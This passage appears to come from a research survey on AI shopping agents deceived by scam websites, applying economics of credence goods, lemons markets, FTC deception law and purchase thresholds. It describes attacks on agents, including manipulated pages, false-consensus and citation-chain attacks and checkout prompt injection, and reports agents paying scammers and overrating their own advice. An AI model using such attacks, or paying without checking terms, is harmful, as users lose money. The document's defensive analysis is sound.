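Crude fakes do not seem to have fooled the agents in ScamWorld. When Wu and colleagues removed the invented reviews, seals and team pages from some of the scam sites, the deception rate rose by 5 points and the detection rate fell by 5. Neither change was statistically conclusive, but the direction suggests that the fake signals made the scams easier for agents to detect. By contrast, Chen and colleagues wrote their manipulated pages to match the quality of real search results, and these pages often deceived the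 models they tested.

In shopping, the source that counts as primary evidence also depends on the question. EchoSpec trains a search agent to go past copies of a claim and find the page that settles the question. For a shop's delivery fee, that is the shop's own page, because the shop sets the fee. An agent trained this way might therefore rely on the seller's terms and skip a forum full of complaints, even when the question is whether the seller will deliver. Looking for a decisive record is still valuable for that question, but the record is somewhere else, for example with earlier customers or a company register.

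### Promises and unverifiable quality

A promise such as "Ships within two days" is neither true nor false when the agent reads it, and no other page can contradict it. Other claims are about present facts that the buyer cannot inspect, such as whether a watch is genuine. Honest and dishonest sellers both describe their watches as genuine. If 90 per cent of each group do so, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the description should not change the agent's estimate of whether the watch is genuine.

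Experiments with false documents mostly concern how much weight a model should give to a document's claim. The claim usually deserves some weight, since even a careless newspaper's statements count as evidence if the newspaper is honest. However, a seller's description of its own honesty can deserve no weight.

Economists have long sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) summarises this classification, which Phillip Nelson introduced in 1970, and the category that Darby and Karni added in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

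| Kind of good | Example | When the buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | petrol | already knows what it is like |
| Search | clothes | on inspection, before buying |
| Experience | wine | after buying or using it |
| Credence | car repairs, medical tests | often not even afterwards |

Buying through a screen probably moves goods down this table, from search goods to experience goods, because an agent cannot feel the cloth of a coat and sees only photographs that the seller chose. Delivery is an experience quality for every product, even a standard phone that the buyer knows well. This may help explain why agents paid in 31 per cent of episodes in ScamWorld's non-delivery scams, a rate exceeded only by investment schemes.

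Credence goods allow deception that lasts even after the purchase. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) attribute this to the same firm diagnosing the fault and selling the repair, with knowledge the customer lacks. In their model of two competing repair shops, no equilibrium is free of fraud. They cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did.

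Fake virus warnings have the same structure, since the page that claims to have found an infection also offers to remove it. The remedy in both cases is a second opinion from someone who is not selling the repair. Search agents could make second opinions cheaper, at least where no physical inspection is needed.

### Why hidden quality drives out honest sellers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that there may be no market at all when buyers cannot judge quality. In one version of his model, with dollars substituted for his abstract units, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides.

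If the going price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are then worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody who understands this will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, owners of the better cars stop selling, the average value to owners drops to $300, and the remaining cars are worth $450 to buyers. At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

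Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives away. An agent that protects its user by refusing every unfamiliar shop also drives away honest business, although refusing may be right for that user.

Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. He observed that American chain restaurants mostly appear on highways between cities, where few customers are local. Travellers rely on the chain's name because, unlike locals, they don't know which independent restaurants are good. An agent in an unfamiliar shop lacks the same kind of knowledge.

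### Signals that cost something

These institutions are informative because a dishonest seller finds them harder to fake than a written claim. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies a market where no court enforces contracts and customers can punish cheating only by no longer buying. A shop that earns $5 on a customer's monthly order loses $60 a year if it cheats that customer out of $40 and the customer leaves, while a scam site that will disappear within weeks has no future profit to lose.

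The penalty also depends on the customer remembering. An agent that keeps no record of earlier purchases might return to the same dishonest shop, and if many buyers used such agents, sellers would have less reason to keep their promises. This is speculation, since none of the experiments above had an agent make repeated purchases.

A money-back guarantee is itself a promise, and a seller who plans to vanish can make one for free. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) cites several cases of sellers who failed to honour their guarantees. It also rejects a guarantee as a defence against a charge of deceptive advertising, because a refund does not make up for the time and expense of returning a large item.

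Payment protection is better evidence because the seller does not control it. If a bank or marketplace can reverse the payment, the refund does not depend on the seller's good will. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that a shop is honest, or odds of 9 to 1, and that shops ask for payment as follows:

| Payment requested | Honest shops | Scam shops | Likelihood ratio for honesty | Probability of honesty afterwards |
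|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card or marketplace with buyer protection | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.96 |
| Transfer to a private account | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | 0.56 |

The percentages are invented, but the calculation is the same one the first section applied to false pages. The method therefore works for shops as well as facts, though it uses different evidence. Agents should give weight to what a seller does, especially when doing the same would be costly for a dishonest seller, and very little to how the seller describes itself.

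### Deception without a false sentence

Under the FTC's policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The definition does not require a false statement. According to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, these elements still underlie the FTC's advertising deception cases after nearly four decades.

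In one case the statement cites, the dealer Peacock Buick sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without disclosing how previous users had treated them. Buyers would naturally assume that nothing had reduced the cars' value, so the silence misled them. The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A low advertised price followed by a fee at checkout fits this description, even if every number on the final screen is correct.

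ReliableRAG scores separate facts, and MIRAGE compares pairs of sentences to find contradictions. Neither would have anything to check when a shop deceives by leaving information out. The closest counterpart in the factual research is EchoSpec, which trains models to abstain when evidence is missing. An agent could in principle be trained the same way to notice that a shop gives no return address or total price, but models were weak at noticing missing information even with factual questions.

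Small print may deserve different treatment when the reader is a program. The FTC discounts disclosures that a reasonable person would overlook, but an agent that receives the page as text gets the footnote in the same form as the headline. The difficulty is then getting the agent to use the footnote. In SusBench, agents did about as badly as people on hidden fees.

A seller can also disclose a bad term plainly. One ScamWorld site offered a loan on condition that the borrower first pay a non-refundable fee of 250,000 toman to a personal account. The agent restated the condition correctly, then paid. The US statute that bans deceptive practices also bans unfair ones, which covers some such cases, and the FTC assesses unfairness separately. A defence for shopping agents likewise needs to check whether the user would want the terms, as well as whether they are true.

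### Exaggeration that misleads nobody

A strict fact-checker would also make the opposite mistake and flag honest shops for harmless boasting, which courts call "puffery". Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, gives the example of a claim to have the cheapest prices in the universe, and quotes a US appeals court on the two forms of puffery. One is a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and the other is a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion.

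The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, but what counts as puffery depends on context. It rejected the defence that "electronic miracle" was puffery in a television antenna advertisement, because the phrase made other grossly exaggerated claims in the advertisement more believable. A claim is also not deceptive just because some people misunderstand it. The FTC's statement quotes an earlier decision that the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive, even though some people might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

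The ScamWorld agents could usually tell scam sites from legitimate ones when asked directly, so models seem well suited to judging a page as a whole. For shops, this looks more promising than checking sentences one at a time, provided the agent does it before it pays.

### When a mistake is a payment

A wrong answer about a film director usually costs the user little, and the user can check it later. A payment to a scammer may be impossible to recover. Suppose a heater costs $120 at a well-known shop and $100 at an unknown one. Buying from the unknown shop saves $20 if it is honest and loses $100 if it is a fraud. If *p* is the probability that the shop is honest, the average result of buying there is

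20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100

This is positive only when *p* is greater than 100/120, or 83 per cent. In general, buying is worthwhile when

*p* > loss / (gain + loss)

The rule for training search agents has the same form, where λ is the loss divided by the gain. In the heater example, λ would be 5. EchoSpec used λ = 0.1 for factual questions, so an agent that had found its evidence should answer at any confidence above 9 per cent. At 10 per cent confidence the agent should answer, but a buyer who used the same threshold in the heater example would lose $88 on average.

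Defences that choose the best available answer are therefore not strict enough for payments. Astute RAG picks the group of passages that the model considers most reliable, and Pham Van and Tran's system answers when its best candidate is more likely right than wrong. In the example above, the agent should refuse to pay a shop that asks for a private transfer, even though the shop has a 0.56 probability of being honest. Training an agent to abstain is still suitable if the penalty for errors is much larger.

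A high threshold for buying need not make an agent overly cautious. If 999 in 1,000 of the shops a user visits are honest, the odds that a given shop is honest start at 999 to 1, and the agent needs only 5 to 1 to buy. It should therefore buy unless it finds evidence about 200 times as common among scams as among honest shops. The starting odds are worse for a steep discount in an unfamiliar advertisement, so less evidence should be enough to stop the purchase.

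Payment protection also lowers the confidence the agent needs before buying, even if scam shops offer it as often as honest ones. If the bank would return $80 of the $100, the loss falls to $20 and the threshold to 50 per cent.

With the same numbers, buying at once at a confidence of 0.9 gains $8 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). A perfect check costing $1 in time and effort would raise this to $17, because the agent would avoid every fraud and still make nine purchases in ten. The check breaks even at a confidence of 0.99, and at 0.999 it would cost more than it saved. Real checks are imperfect, so they are worth less.

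Telling the ScamWorld agents that payments were real changed little, perhaps because the size of the loss had little effect on their decisions or because they already treated the payments as real.

### What the user agreed to

A user who asks an agent to book a flat authorises it to pay someone on terms the user has not seen, whereas asking who won the World Cup does not authorise a model to believe any particular answer. The booking agent must decide which terms the request covers. In ScamWorld, some agents treated the request as permission and others treated it as a limit. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between giving an agent an explicit budget and whether it went ahead after raising a concern.

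In the experiments with one contradicting sentence, telling commercial models which source to use worked well because the instruction addressed the exact conflict. Shoppers usually can't give such a specific instruction because they don't know, for example, that an activation fee will appear on the fourth page. General instructions still help somewhat, as the one-sentence scam warning did in ScamWorld.

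Wu and colleagues suggest that developers have agents check the material terms of a transaction before the final action, without restricting legitimate tasks. The FTC's standard for materiality could help define those terms. The FTC presumes that information about a product's cost, safety, effectiveness or central characteristics is material, and it does not judge whether the buyer's preferences are sensible. By that standard, an agent could accept a shop's packaging policy without asking but would have to check with its user before sending a deposit to a stranger. Nobody has tested such a rule on ScamWorld.

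The user's request to buy something also makes it harder to defend against prompt injection. A checkout consists largely of instructions, such as to enter an address or confirm a payment, and an agent that ignored them all could not buy anything. The agent has to distinguish the steps that carry out the user's request from those that add to it.

### Where the two problems are the same

Much of the research on false documents also applies to shopping deception. Chen and colleagues' manipulated pages promoted products and services using the same methods that mislead models about facts. In the false-consensus attack, an apparent institution, a news site and a forum all recommended the same invented brand. In the citation chain, a review cited the institution, and a forum post cited both. Shopping agents therefore need to recognise when sources share an origin as much as research agents do. Asking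 a model to grade its own advice is unlikely to be enough. When an attack succeeded, the model that gave the advice rated the advice's credibility 0.31 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an outside model that did not know about the attack.

Agents also stop investigating too early in both settings. The ScamWorld agents that paid took a median of two actions between first seeing the decisive warning sign and completing the harmful step. The agent opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of those 492 episodes. GPT-5.4 likewise searched less in *DRNOISE* once it had found a ready-made answer.

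The differences described above are also differences between kinds of claim, and some factual questions share them. A wrong drug dose can do more harm than a lost deposit, and a company is often the only source for its own plans. A single shop page may contain claims of every kind:

| Claim on the page | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Official ALDI store" | fact | the chain's own website |
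| "Delivery costs $4" | term set by the seller | the final total at the checkout |
| "Ships within two days" | promise | earlier buyers' experience |
| "The best heater in the world" | puffery | nothing needs to |
| "Your computer is infected" | diagnosis by the seller | an independent scan |

An agent can use ordinary research to check facts about the seller, such as when its web address was registered, whether it has a licence and whether a regulator has published a warning. Sellers cannot easily alter such records. Chen and colleagues similarly assumed that their attacker could publish pages but did not control government sites, universities or Wikipedia. A search agent trained to find primary evidence should be as useful for these checks as it is for factual questions.

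A warning in such a record is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average to do so. If a list catches a fifth of scam sites and no honest ones, every listed site is a scam, but an unlisted site's odds of being a scam fall only to 0.8 times what they were. An agent that gave a site a 10 per cent chance of being a scam should lower that to about 8 per cent after finding no warning.
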